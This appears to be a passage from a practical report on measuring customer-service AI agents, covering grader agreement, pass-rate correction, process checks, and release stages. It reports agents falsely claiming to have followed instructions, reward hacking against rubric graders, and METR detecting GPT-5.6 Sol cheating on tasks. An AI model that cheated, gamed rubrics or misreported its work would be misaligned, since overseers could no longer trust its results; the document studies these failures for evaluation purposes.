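The researchers scored a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. If one grader chose a win and the other a tie, that counted as half agreement. Agreement between two experts averaged 71%. Graders who picked one of the three verdicts at random would average about 56%, so by that rough baseline the experts were about a third of the way from chance to complete agreement.

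Graders may disagree partly because they weigh qualities differently. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, so a grader who cares most about appearance will rank them differently from one who cares most about accuracy. Appearance clearly mattered to human graders, since GPT-5's win rate with them rose by five points when the researchers told it to check its own formatting, among other things.

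Disagreement of this size matters less for an average than for a single verdict. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, so individual quirks largely cancel out over 220 tasks. A company can use these averages to compare two models, but it can't rely on one expert's verdict in the same way when deciding whether to send a particular report to a client.

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original results, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human's or better. By December, Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) was discussing a win rate of 70.9%, apparently for GPT-5.2. Much stronger models have come out since, but the result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) contain no GDPval score.

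According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis objected that GDPval puts every detail the model needs in the prompt, though gathering those details is a large part of most jobs. It also cited the 71% agreement as a weakness. In SemiAnalysis's own test, GDPx, one task buries the facts of a company takeover in about 2,000 files, and the best model completes only 12% of the work across the whole test. SemiAnalysis was launching GDPx as a rival to GDPval, so it had a reason to find fault, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge much the same limits. They left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, and they found that models did worse when given less context.

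That exclusion may be the most important detail for a company, because experts disagreed this much even about work with full instructions and little that was unwritten. Handlers who judge goodwill credits from a vague procedure could easily disagree more. A detailed rubric may help. On the finance and law questions in Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, where experts wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question, two experts agreed 79.6% of the time. But that figure isn't directly comparable with GDPval's, because judging criteria one by one is a different task from choosing between two whole pieces of work.

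### Calibrating an AI grader

Experts who take an hour per comparison can't grade 400 replies a week, so most companies will want a model to do some of the grading. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. In Scale AI's benchmark, the model o4-mini agreed with experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

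Such figures help set a realistic target for an AI grader. If two handlers agree on 80% of replies, nobody should expect the grader to match either of them on 95%. A grader that did would probably have picked up that handler's habits. So the people have to agree with each other first. In Trace2Eval, Shi and colleagues settled the human scores before they adjusted the AI grader.

The company needs a reference set of replies, each with a verdict that its experts have agreed on. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), a guide for managers, calls the equivalent a "golden set". It suggests starting with dozens of example inputs matched to the outputs the company wants, and reviewing 50 to 100 outputs from an early version of the system to see how it fails. It also warns against leaving technical staff to decide alone what serves customers best.

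For the broadband company, two handlers might separately grade the same 300 replies, including at least 100 bad ones, while the head of complaints settles their disagreements and records her reasons. The company then gives half of the graded replies to whoever writes the AI grader's instructions. The writer doesn't see the other half until the instructions are finished, because a grader adjusted on particular replies will look better on those than on new ones. If the grader does badly on the second half, the company should find new replies for the next test instead of adjusting against the same ones again.

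Anthropic advises that once ordinary software has checked the amounts, a model should judge each remaining quality in a separate request. It also advises letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence. Otherwise, a grader that hasn't received the customer's bill may invent a verdict.

Specific criteria also help. Dhole and Agichtein had AI graders compare physicians' replies with deliberately bad ones that a model had written to suit the rubrics of unrelated questions. The graders often marked both replies as meeting broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness. They told the two apart more often when the criteria were written for each question.

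AI graders may still be unable to evaluate some work. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tested agents on 240 freelance projects that included video, audio and 3D models, and concluded that automated systems couldn't yet evaluate the results. GDPval excluded 12 of its 220 tasks from automated grading, some because the grader had no internet access or could run only one programming language.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused GDPval's tasks with models as judges, and three small models from different companies gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. Models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes, so even when AI graders agree, a company still has to compare their verdicts with those of its own experts.

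### Correcting the pass rate

A single agreement figure also doesn't show which mistakes a grader makes. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs, and all 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was correct. Most accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. If nearly all the work is good, a grader like this agrees with experts most of the time even though it misses most of the faults.

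The company should therefore measure two rates on the unseen half of its reference set: the share of good replies the grader passes and the share of bad replies it passes. Suppose these are 98% and 50%, and the grader passes 85% of this week's replies. If *p* is the true share of good replies, the passes consist of 98% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones:

0.85 = 0.98*p* + 0.50(1 − *p*)

*p* = (0.85 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50) ≈ 0.73

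After correcting for the grader's errors, only about 73% of the 400 replies are good. About 108 are bad, compared with the 60 the grader reported. Of the 340 that passed, about 54 are bad, or nearly one in six. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

A lenient grader distorts the figure even more. Suppose the company used one that passed 96% of good replies and 75% of bad ones, close to the rates *Beyond Consensus* found for most models. The same measured 85% would then mean a true rate of about 48%.

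The correction depends on how accurately the two rates are measured. If the company had tested the grader on 20 bad replies and it had passed ten, the real share of bad replies it passes could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The true pass rate could then be anywhere from 54% to 81%. With 100 bad replies, that second range narrows to roughly 66% to 78%, before allowing for errors in the other figures. The reference set therefore needs far more bad replies than an ordinary week would supply. Adding them doesn't distort the correction, because it uses separate rates for good and bad replies.

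The rates also apply only to the kind of replies the company tested. If a new version of the agent makes subtle mistakes instead of obvious ones, the grader may miss 80% of the bad replies instead of 50%, and the old correction will overstate the agent's performance. If the grader passes 45% of replies, the formula gives an impossible negative result, which means that the rates no longer apply or that the sample is very small.

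And the correction applies only to the total. The manager can use it to estimate that about 54 bad replies got through, but somebody has to read the replies to find out which ones.

### Length, order and style

Some grading errors follow a pattern unrelated to quality. For example, graders tend to reward longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) tested the same GPT-4 model with instructions to answer concisely or at length, and the model's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 23% to 64%. Correcting for length narrowed the range to 42–52%.

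When a grader compares two answers, their order can also affect the verdict. In the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, GPT-4 gave the same verdict about 65% of the time when the researchers swapped the two answers. Current models may well be less affected by padding and order, but a company can test its own grader in an hour. It can pad 30 replies with a polite paragraph that adds nothing and see how many scores rise. For comparisons, it can run every pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

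Graders may also favour work that resembles their own. GDPval's automated grader, built from GPT-5, came closest to human agreement on work by other companies' models and did less well on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often prefer their own answers. Part of the drop probably has another cause, because human experts also agreed less about work by the more capable models, which was harder to tell from a person's.

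The broadband company's agent and grader might both run on the same model because the company has one supplier. It could have another supplier's model grade the same reference set and compare the two graders' mistakes. If the original grader passes many more of the agent's bad replies than the second does, but no more of the bad replies that people wrote, it is probably biased towards its own model's style. Hiding the writer's name won't fix this, because the style still gives the writer away, as it did to some extent with GDPval's human experts.

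### When the grader is wrong

These checks detect disagreement between graders, but sometimes the test itself is at fault. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" for not matching "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce certain results exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model less restrictive software, the score rose to 95%. The research organisation METR also found tasks where the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grader required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions failed.

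Anthropic recommends reading many traces together with their grades before trusting a score. A failing grade should seem fair to the person reading the trace. If an agent fails the same task in all 100 attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than the agent. For each task, somebody should also write an answer known to be good and confirm that it passes.

The two companies' guides differ slightly on how much to check a grader later. Anthropic thinks occasional human review is enough once the grader has proved reliable, while OpenAI wants an expert to audit it regularly and read the system's logs directly. Both companies sell the models that do the grading. Neither guide gives evidence that its routine works better than another, and OpenAI admits that no definitive process has emerged.

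Regular audits seem the safer choice while the grader still passes half of the bad replies. They should focus on the replies it passes, because customers and handlers will complain when it rejects good ones, but nobody rechecks the ones it passes. If a handler reads 30 of the week's 340 passes without seeing the grader's notes, she should find about five bad replies. If she finds 12, the grader has become less reliable since the company last measured it, or the agent has started making a new kind of mistake.

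## Checking that a pass means the work was done properly

Two customers phone a bank about payments they didn't authorise, and each speaks to an AI agent. Both agents find the transaction, file a dispute with the right details and get the customer to confirm it, so the bank's records look the same in both cases. But this bank requires customers to confirm a phoned report in writing. Under a US rule, Regulation E, it must tell them this during the call and give them the address to write to. Only one agent did so, and the other customer doesn't know that she has to write.

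*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to separate two kinds of check. A result check looks at the final records, for example whether the dispute exists and names the right transaction. A process check looks in the trace for steps the agent took, such as giving a notice or getting consent. Both disputes pass the result check, but the one without the notice fails the process check, so its pass on the result check is a false pass.

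False passes are easy to confuse with what *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success, where an agent tells the customer it has finished a job when it hasn't. A company can catch false success by comparing the agent's message with the company's records. That comparison won't catch a false pass, because the records are right.

### Four in five right results broke a rule

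Yu and colleagues wrote 120 customer-service tasks, 20 in each of six regulated fields. An AI model plays the customer, and the agent has to question it, look things up and draft the dispute, claim or payment plan. In the standard set-up, the software submits the draft once the customer has confirmed the details, and the agent can't submit it itself.

For the process checks, the researchers took 55 duties from published regulations and removed duplicates, which left 53 "rule cards". Each card cites its source and states when the duty applies, what the agent must do and what evidence the trace should contain. The card for the bank dispute applies when the customer reports an error orally and the bank wants written confirmation. The trace should contain a message with the requirement and the address, sent before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft.

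Fixed checks cover the order of steps and permissions, such as whether the customer confirmed the draft before anyone submitted it. An AI grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks the wording, such as whether the agent promised an outcome it couldn't guarantee. A run must pass both to pass on process.

Seven models each attempted every task once, which gave 840 runs. The result was correct in 582 runs (69%), but only 116 (14%) also passed on process. The other 466 runs with a correct result (80%) were false passes.

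| Field | Right result | Right result and process |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94% | 6% |
| Government benefits | 84% | 4% |
| Insurance | 81% | 18% |
| Utilities | 76% | 26% |
| Telecommunications | 67% | 26% |
| Healthcare | 14% | 2% |

A company that chose a model by results alone could choose badly. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.1 both got 77.5% of results right, but 13% of DeepSeek's runs passed both checks, compared with 22% of GLM's. GPT-5.4 got only 64% of results right, yet 21% of its runs passed both. Each model was tested on 120 tasks, so many of these gaps could be due to chance. Only 6 of the 21 comparisons between pairs of models were statistically significant.

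### How much the 80% depends on the grading

Each agent received policy instructions for its task but not the complete grading specification, so some failures may come from missing instructions rather than disobeyed ones.

Some of the checks also go further than the law. Regulation E doesn't mention drafts, so the researchers chose the deadline for the notice themselves, using a point they could see in the trace. In the insurance tasks, the agent must read a summary of the policy before checking whether the caller has authority to report a claim. The cited regulations don't prescribe this sequence, which comes from the companies' usual workflow. Agents broke that order in 47 of the 466 false passes, although many of those runs had other faults.

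The AI grader labels each finding critical, major or minor, but a single failure of any severity fails the run. In one insurance run, the agent never checked whether the caller had authority to report the loss. It also corrected the draft after giving the required notices and didn't properly link those notices to the new version. Most managers would worry about the first fault and some would forgive the second, but either was enough to fail the run.

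As with KWBench's mandatory criteria, fairly reliable agents can score very low under such a rule. An agent that met each of ten requirements 85% of the time, independently, would meet all ten only about 20% of the time, which matches the share of correct results here that also passed on process. The other 80% could therefore have failed even if the agents met most of their requirements.

Three senior software engineers reviewed how the researchers had turned regulations into checks, but no lawyer independently validated the checks. Yu and colleagues warn that a false pass does not establish that anyone broke the law. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, partly funded the work.

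The comparison with human judgement is more reassuring. An expert read 120 runs by one of the models and agreed with the AI grader on 106 of them (88%). The expert upheld 83 of the grader's 87 fails but would have failed 10 of the 33 runs it passed. On this sample, the grader was slightly too lenient and so understated how common process failures were. But the researchers had used the same runs to refine the grader, which inflates the 88%, and they used only one expert, so they couldn't measure how far experts would agree with each other. When GPT-6 Astra regraded 720 of the runs, the share that passed both checks rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%.

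Changing the rules had a much larger effect than changing the grader. When GPT-5.4 could submit cases itself, the share of its runs that passed both checks fell from 21% to under 1%. But the grading still penalised agents for submitting anything directly. Without the checks on submission, the share was 18%, and the difference from 21% could be due to chance.

The 80% is therefore the share of correct results that had at least one fault on a strict checklist. Yu and colleagues didn't test trained staff on the same tasks, so we don't know how many of the staff's calls would pass.

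### Similar tests with larger and smaller gaps

Other researchers have found many false passes in τ-bench, an older test of customer-service agents, and its successor τ²-bench. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls them "corrupt success" and, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs it examined in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on τ²-bench. That is close to CXBENCH's 80%, but probably by coincidence, since such figures depend on how many rules each test contains and how strictly it applies them.

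Agents look much better in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), from the business-software company Salesforce. Each of its 555 tasks has a "contract" that lists only the checks its designers thought relevant. These can cover the agent's actions and their order, the details it entered, its reply, the final records and anything it must not do. Sixteen systems met the whole contract on 64% to 84% of tasks.

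For four systems, the researchers also calculated that grading only the reply would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points. In one run, the agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed, and the only sign of the mistake was the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. The result check caught a fault that the process checks missed, so a company needs both.

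The contrast with CXBENCH's 14% doesn't prove that Salesforce tested better agents, because the two tests used different tasks and had no models in common. Salesforce's agents may also have made errors that its test didn't check for.

Banerjee and colleagues also show why it isn't enough to look for forbidden actions. An agent can obey every prohibition by doing nothing. On the 165 tasks with prohibitions, agents obeyed all of them in 91% of attempts but met the full contract in only 67%. In 644 of the 876 failed attempts, the agent broke no prohibition but left out or mishandled something it was supposed to do.

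### Taking the agent's word for it

Asking an agent whether it followed the procedure takes less effort than reading its traces, but the agent may say it did when it didn't. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested how closely agents' claims match what they do. In its main example, an auditor tells an AI system to open 50 files one at a time. The system agrees, then processes all of them with a single command. In 60 sessions with the default wording, none of six models read the files individually, although they claimed to have followed the instruction in at least 90% of sessions.

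The 0% reflects less badly on the models than it seems to. Shin gives the default wording as "check these files", and if the models received no other instruction, it was reasonable to check them all with a single command. When the prompt forbade reading files in batches, compliance varied among the models, all of which are now old: Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini always complied, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small complied at least 90% of the time, Llama 3.3 complied 10% of the time, and GPT-4o never did. In another experiment, a single correction from the user fixed all 30 sessions that used the default wording.

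Compliance also depended on the task. When told to, the models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions, but masked personal data before analysing it in only 4%. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards text people like, since written reasons improve a reply and masking doesn't. This is plausible, but he didn't compare models trained with different rewards.

Shin's evidence on detection is more useful to a company. Nine people read the agents' text without the tool records. Fifteen of the items came from sessions where the agent had followed the procedure, and the majority didn't correctly identify any of them. Shin's proof that no reader of the text could reliably do better nearly assumes its conclusion, because it defines the gap as the part of an agent's behaviour that its text doesn't predict and assumes that this part is independent of the text. A company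 can decide without a proof that its grader should check the trace for each lookup and ignore the agent's assurances.

### Which steps deserve a check

If the broadband company responded to results like these by grading every step in its procedure, it would penalise agents that had done nothing wrong, such as one that opened the contact history before the bills. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide for developers of coding agents, advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, because the model may find an unexpected but correct path. It suggests having an AI grader judge whether the chosen steps solved the problem and were safe. Banerjee and colleagues specify an order in only 164 of their 555 tasks, and they don't require an agent to follow the route their reference agent took.

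The two bank disputes suggest a way to choose. The company can imagine two runs that end with the same records, where the agent took a particular step in one and skipped it in the other. If somebody would have good reason to object to the run without the step, the step deserves a check. For the company's billing agent, the answers might look like this:

| Step | What is wrong if the agent skips it but the credit is right | Check |
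|---|---|---|
| Tell the customer about the ombudsman | She may not know how to challenge the decision | Fail the run if the notice is missing |
| Open the last three bills | The amount was a lucky guess, and the next one may be wrong | Look for the bills in the trace before the decision |
| Wait for the network team to confirm an outage | The company would also pay for outages that never happened | Compare the times of the confirmation and the credit |
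| Open only this customer's account | Another customer has lost some privacy | Fail the run if the agent tried to open another account |
| Look up bills before contacts | Nothing | None |

The bills are an example of why a correct result isn't always enough. In Schabert and Peters's trials, some agents also gave correct answers after skipping the prescribed checks, but a company can't rely on agents that skip checks to keep getting the answer right.

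A check can also confirm that the agent took a step without confirming that it used the result. A `get_bills` call in the trace shows that the agent requested the bills, but it may have ignored them, as agents in SOP-Bench did with patients' insurance details. The grader should therefore check that the agent's reasons match what the bills contain, as well as checking for the call.

Some faults don't appear in any single trace. *Beyond Task Completion* warns that an agent may demand extra proof of identity from certain groups of customers. Each conversation could pass every check, so the company would have to compare how often the agent asks each group for extra proof. The same paper notes that a result check gives equal credit to a case settled in 3 exchanges and one that took 20, though the customer would notice the difference.

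Before using its process checks on the agent, the company should try them on people. Two experienced handlers could each answer ten complaints with the agent's tools while the software records what they do. If a check fails work that the head of complaints would approve, the company should rewrite or drop the check. It can also avoid CXBENCH's all-or-nothing rule by failing a run only for serious faults and counting minor ones separately.

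### Following the rule and missing the point

Even well-chosen checks become less reliable once people or agents work towards them. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

This can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose the broadband company tries 20 versions of its instructions and keeps the one with the highest rubric score. The winner is probably better than most, but grading errors probably also raised its score. If real quality and grading error both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount, about half of the winner's lead over the average comes from grading error. This is called regressional Goodhart, and the company can correct for it by testing the winner again on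 new complaints.

The damage can be greater when the people being measured change their behaviour. In a work-to-rule, staff protest by doing exactly what the rules require. The political scientist James Scott described how Paris taxi drivers stopped traffic by obeying every regulation in the highway code. The protest works because the job depends on judgement that isn't in the rules.

An agent can do something similar without any grievance. The company's rubric gives three points for stating the reason for a decision. A lenient grader could give all three to "We made this decision in line with our policy", though the customer would not learn the reason. Requiring the reason to mention the disputed charge would rule out that reply, but the agent could still name the charge and explain it badly. A grader who knows that the criterion exists so that the customer can challenge the decision is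 more likely to notice a bad explanation.

### Models trained to please a rubric

Adjusting an agent's instructions a few times puts only mild pressure on a rubric, but training puts far more on it. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, an AI grader scores them against a rubric, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method for work that has no single correct answer.

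*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias is the part of the score that the grader gives by mistake, such as for unnecessary length. Suppose a model's replies start with an average true quality of 6.0 and a bias of 0.5, for an average score of 6.5. After training, true quality has fallen to 5.8 but bias has risen to 1.6, so the average score is 7.4. The developer sees the score rise by 0.9, although the replies have become worse. The paper's term for this is reward hacking. The developer can't detect it from the score alone, because the score combines quality and bias.

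A second grader may reveal that a model has learned to exploit the first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained small models on medical and science rubrics, then had both the training grader and a stronger one score their replies on different tests. The models were learning to satisfy the training grader without writing better replies. To counter this, the researchers removed a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the model never had a fixed list to exploit. This raised the stronger grader's scores by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and up to 7% on ResearchQA, and narrowed the gap between the two graders. The gains are modest, and the stronger grader is also a model, which may share some of the weaker one's biases.

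Better grading can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used leading AI models as graders to compare a model before and after training. The graders preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without it. If a rubric doesn't mention accuracy, relevance or concision, a model can earn points by including everything on the list while its replies get worse in those respects. Checking the criteria more strictly during training reduced the graders' preference for the original but didn't remove it.

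*RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing a rubric's faults before training starts, as well as taking precautions during training. A company that only writes instructions can apply the idea of changing what is rewarded by withholding some criteria from whoever adjusts the agent. If scores rise on the known criteria but not on the withheld ones, the agent has probably become better at meeting the known criteria without doing the work better. The company can also show handlers an old and a new reply without the rubric and ask which they would send.

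But hiding a duty from the agent would be unfair and sometimes dangerous. If the agent isn't told about the ombudsman notice, the company is responsible for the failure. Held-out criteria should test qualities that follow from the stated aims, such as whether a customer could explain the decision after reading the reply. Once somebody uses a held-out criterion to improve the agent, the company needs a new one.

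### Three scores for the same model

The way an evaluator counts rule-breaking can greatly change a result. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

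METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or taking advantage of a loophole. R&D World reports the estimates under three ways of counting those attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
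| As success | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behaviour. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model may not have done. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

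A company deciding what to delegate should probably prefer METR's usual rule, since it can't use work produced by cheating. Someone worried about the model's maximum capability shouldn't treat 11.3 hours as a ceiling. Both depend on METR having detected the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as an ordinary success.

The broadband company has the same choice with false passes. Suppose its agent posts the right credit for 340 of 400 complaints, but never opened the bills in 90 of those 340. If the company counts the 90 as successes, the agent's success rate is 85%. If it counts them as failures, the rate is 62.5%. If it leaves them out as invalid tests, the rate is 250 out of 310, or 81%, which is almost as high as counting them as successes. The company should choose the rule before it sees the results, and report the number of false passes next to the rate.

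## Setting the bar for release and keeping it current

Before the broadband company lets its agent answer real customers, someone has to decide what success rate is good enough. The natural comparison is with the company's own staff, but it has probably never graded their replies.

### Comparing the agent with staff

For one week, handlers could answer complaints with the new procedure while the agent drafts its own reply to each one, which nobody sends. Two graders then mark 300 pairs of replies without knowing who wrote which. Suppose they get these results:

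| | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that pass the rubric | 246 (82%) | 258 (86%) |
| Serious errors | 4 | 0 |

The managers should set their limits before they see the results. Suppose they decided to accept an agent with a pass rate up to three points below the staff's. With 300 replies each, the agent's four-point lead is uncertain by about six points either way, so the agent could be anywhere from two points worse than the staff to ten points better, all of which is within the limit.

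Serious errors need their own definition and a much lower limit. A wrong refund fails a gate, but the company can correct it on the next bill, whereas it can't take back a letter that gives one customer's address to another. The staff made all four serious errors, but the agent's clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the agent and the staff were equally likely to make serious errors, the staff would still make all four about 6% of the time.

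A combined score would not distinguish serious errors from minor ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Severity ranges from 0.25 for the mildest violations to 1 for the most severe. An agent that commits a mild violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1%. The paper treats this score as a hard limit and keeps it out of the overall average, because an average can hide rare disasters. The company should go further and set separate limits for serious and minor errors.

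Staff performance is sometimes too low a bar. If handlers forget the ombudsman notice in one reply in ten, the company can't let its agent do the same, because the law requires the notice every time.

### What 300 clean replies prove

The agent made no serious errors in 300 replies, but its true error rate is probably not zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 300 replies is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. At 400 complaints a week, a 1% rate would mean four serious errors a week. When a sample contains no errors, statisticians approximate this 95% upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of replies.

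| Replies reviewed | Serious errors found | Highest rate still plausible | Errors a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 6 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0.25% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

These figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with a true rate as high as 2%, or eight a week. The figures also assume that the replies are a random sample of the work the agent will do. Three hundred replies about double billing would not show how the agent handles fraud. Only about ten customers a year mention a death in the family, so even a full year of complaints would include too few of these cases to test the agent on them. The company has to invent test cases for rare events or keep sending those complaints to a manager.

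Reviewing 3,000 replies at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours. Few companies will do that before release, so most will have to limit the damage an undetected error can cause.

### Getting it right every time

Suppose the agent handles 90% of complaints correctly, and a landlord files four complaints about double billing, one for each of four flats. If the results are independent, the agent gets all four right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). But they probably aren't independent, because an agent that misreads one of these complaints is likely to misread the other three.

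The difference shows up in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work. GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 48 tasks. It got 31% of the tasks right every time and 54% right at least once, so its average success rate must have been between 39% and 46%. With the same independent chance of success on every attempt, the model would have got all three right on at most about 10% of tasks. Instead, its results on a given task were mostly the same each time.

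For a company, failures that cluster like this are easier to manage than random ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging the results. Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time can score differently. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each complaint right scores 0.64. An agent that handles ten equally common kinds of complaint, always getting nine right and the tenth wrong, scores 1. Once the company has identified the tenth kind, it can give those complaints to staff. It can't do that with the first agent, which could get any complaint wrong.

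Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Stronger models have come out since, but a company shouldn't assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent.

Estimates from a few runs are unstable. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates its chance of *k* successes in a row as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of *n* trials. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten trials, its estimated chance of eight successes in a row is 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent whose true success rate is 80% would satisfy eight independent users in a row about 17% of the time. One more success in the trials would have raised the estimate to 20%.

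An agent that handles one complaint correctly every time may still fail on similar ones. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gave agents ten versions of each type of office task. With each of four models, one kind of agent got at least one version right on 33% to 55% of the task types, but didn't get all ten right on any type. According to the paper, an automation that works four times in five still needs supervision. The broadband company should therefore vary the names, amounts and dates in its test complaints, as well as repeating each one.

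### Widening authority in stages

The company can release the agent with limited autonomy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), describes five tiers of autonomy for agents at banks. Mike Hsu used to run the US agency that supervises national banks.

At the lowest tier, T0, the agent only reads or suggests. At T1, a person starts each action. At T2, the agent works through several steps, but a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain. At T4, it acts without approval, and software blocks anything outside the agent's limits.

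For the broadband company, the stages might look like this, with invented conditions:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Read records and draft replies for handlers to send | No serious error in 300 drafts, and a pass rate at most three points below the staff's |
| Approval | Post a credit and send a reply after a handler approves both | No serious error in 1,200 proposals, and handlers catch at least 90% of planted errors |
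| Simple cases | Settle double billings alone, with one $20 credit each | Three months with no serious error found and no rise in repeat complaints |
| Full procedure | Settle every complaint the procedure covers, with credits up to $40 | None, though bereavements still go to a manager |

The approval stage also gives the company the large sample that was impractical before. Handlers have to read all 400 proposals a week anyway, so they review 1,200 in three weeks.

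The sample is useful only if handlers read the proposals. People who supervise a system that is usually right tend to start approving its proposals by reflex. Hsu and colleagues would count such an agent as T3, whatever its settings, because in practice nobody is checking each action. They suggest looking at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and planting wrong proposals that the software stops before they take effect.

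Suppose the company plants 40 errors and its handlers catch 24, or 60%. If they then find no serious errors in 1,200 proposals, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4% instead of 0.25%, or nearly two errors a week. The agent would stay at the approval stage until the handlers caught a larger share, perhaps by reviewing fewer proposals each.

The actions available to an agent matter as much as its autonomy. Hsu and colleagues list 12 classes of action, ordered roughly by how hard they are to reverse, and note that an agent that only reads records without approval can be less risky than one that drafts bank transfers for one-click approval. They rate messages to customers as hard to reverse, so the broadband company should be at least as careful about letting the agent write to customers as about letting it post credits.

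### A job description for the agent

Somebody has to write these decisions down where handlers, engineers and auditors can all find them. One template comes from AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP01 Establish well-defined agent roles, responsibilities, and success criteria*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business. It recommends giving each agent a written job description that technical and business staff both sign. Filled in for the broadband company, it might read:

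| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle complaints about bills and outages under the current procedure |
| Who depends on it | Customers, handlers, finance, compliance |
| Autonomy | Approval stage: nothing goes out until a handler approves it |
| Success criteria | No serious errors in the latest 1,200 replies; pass rate within three points of the staff's; no more repeat complaints than staff get |
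| Out of scope | Cancellations and suspected fraud |
| Escalation | To the duty manager, with the records and a specific question |
| Owner and review | Head of complaints, every quarter and after any change of model, tool or policy |

AWS warns against choosing criteria just because they are easy to measure, such as setting a target for response time and none for solving the customer's problem. But an agent could score well on the criteria AWS gives as examples, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, by giving every customer a credit. The description above therefore includes the pass rate under the rubric.

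Amazon has a commercial interest in this guidance, in which it tells readers to enforce an agent's limits with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and publish the agent's description in AWS Agent Registry. The broadband company could instead keep the description in a shared folder and enforce the credit limit in its billing system.

### Keeping the standard current

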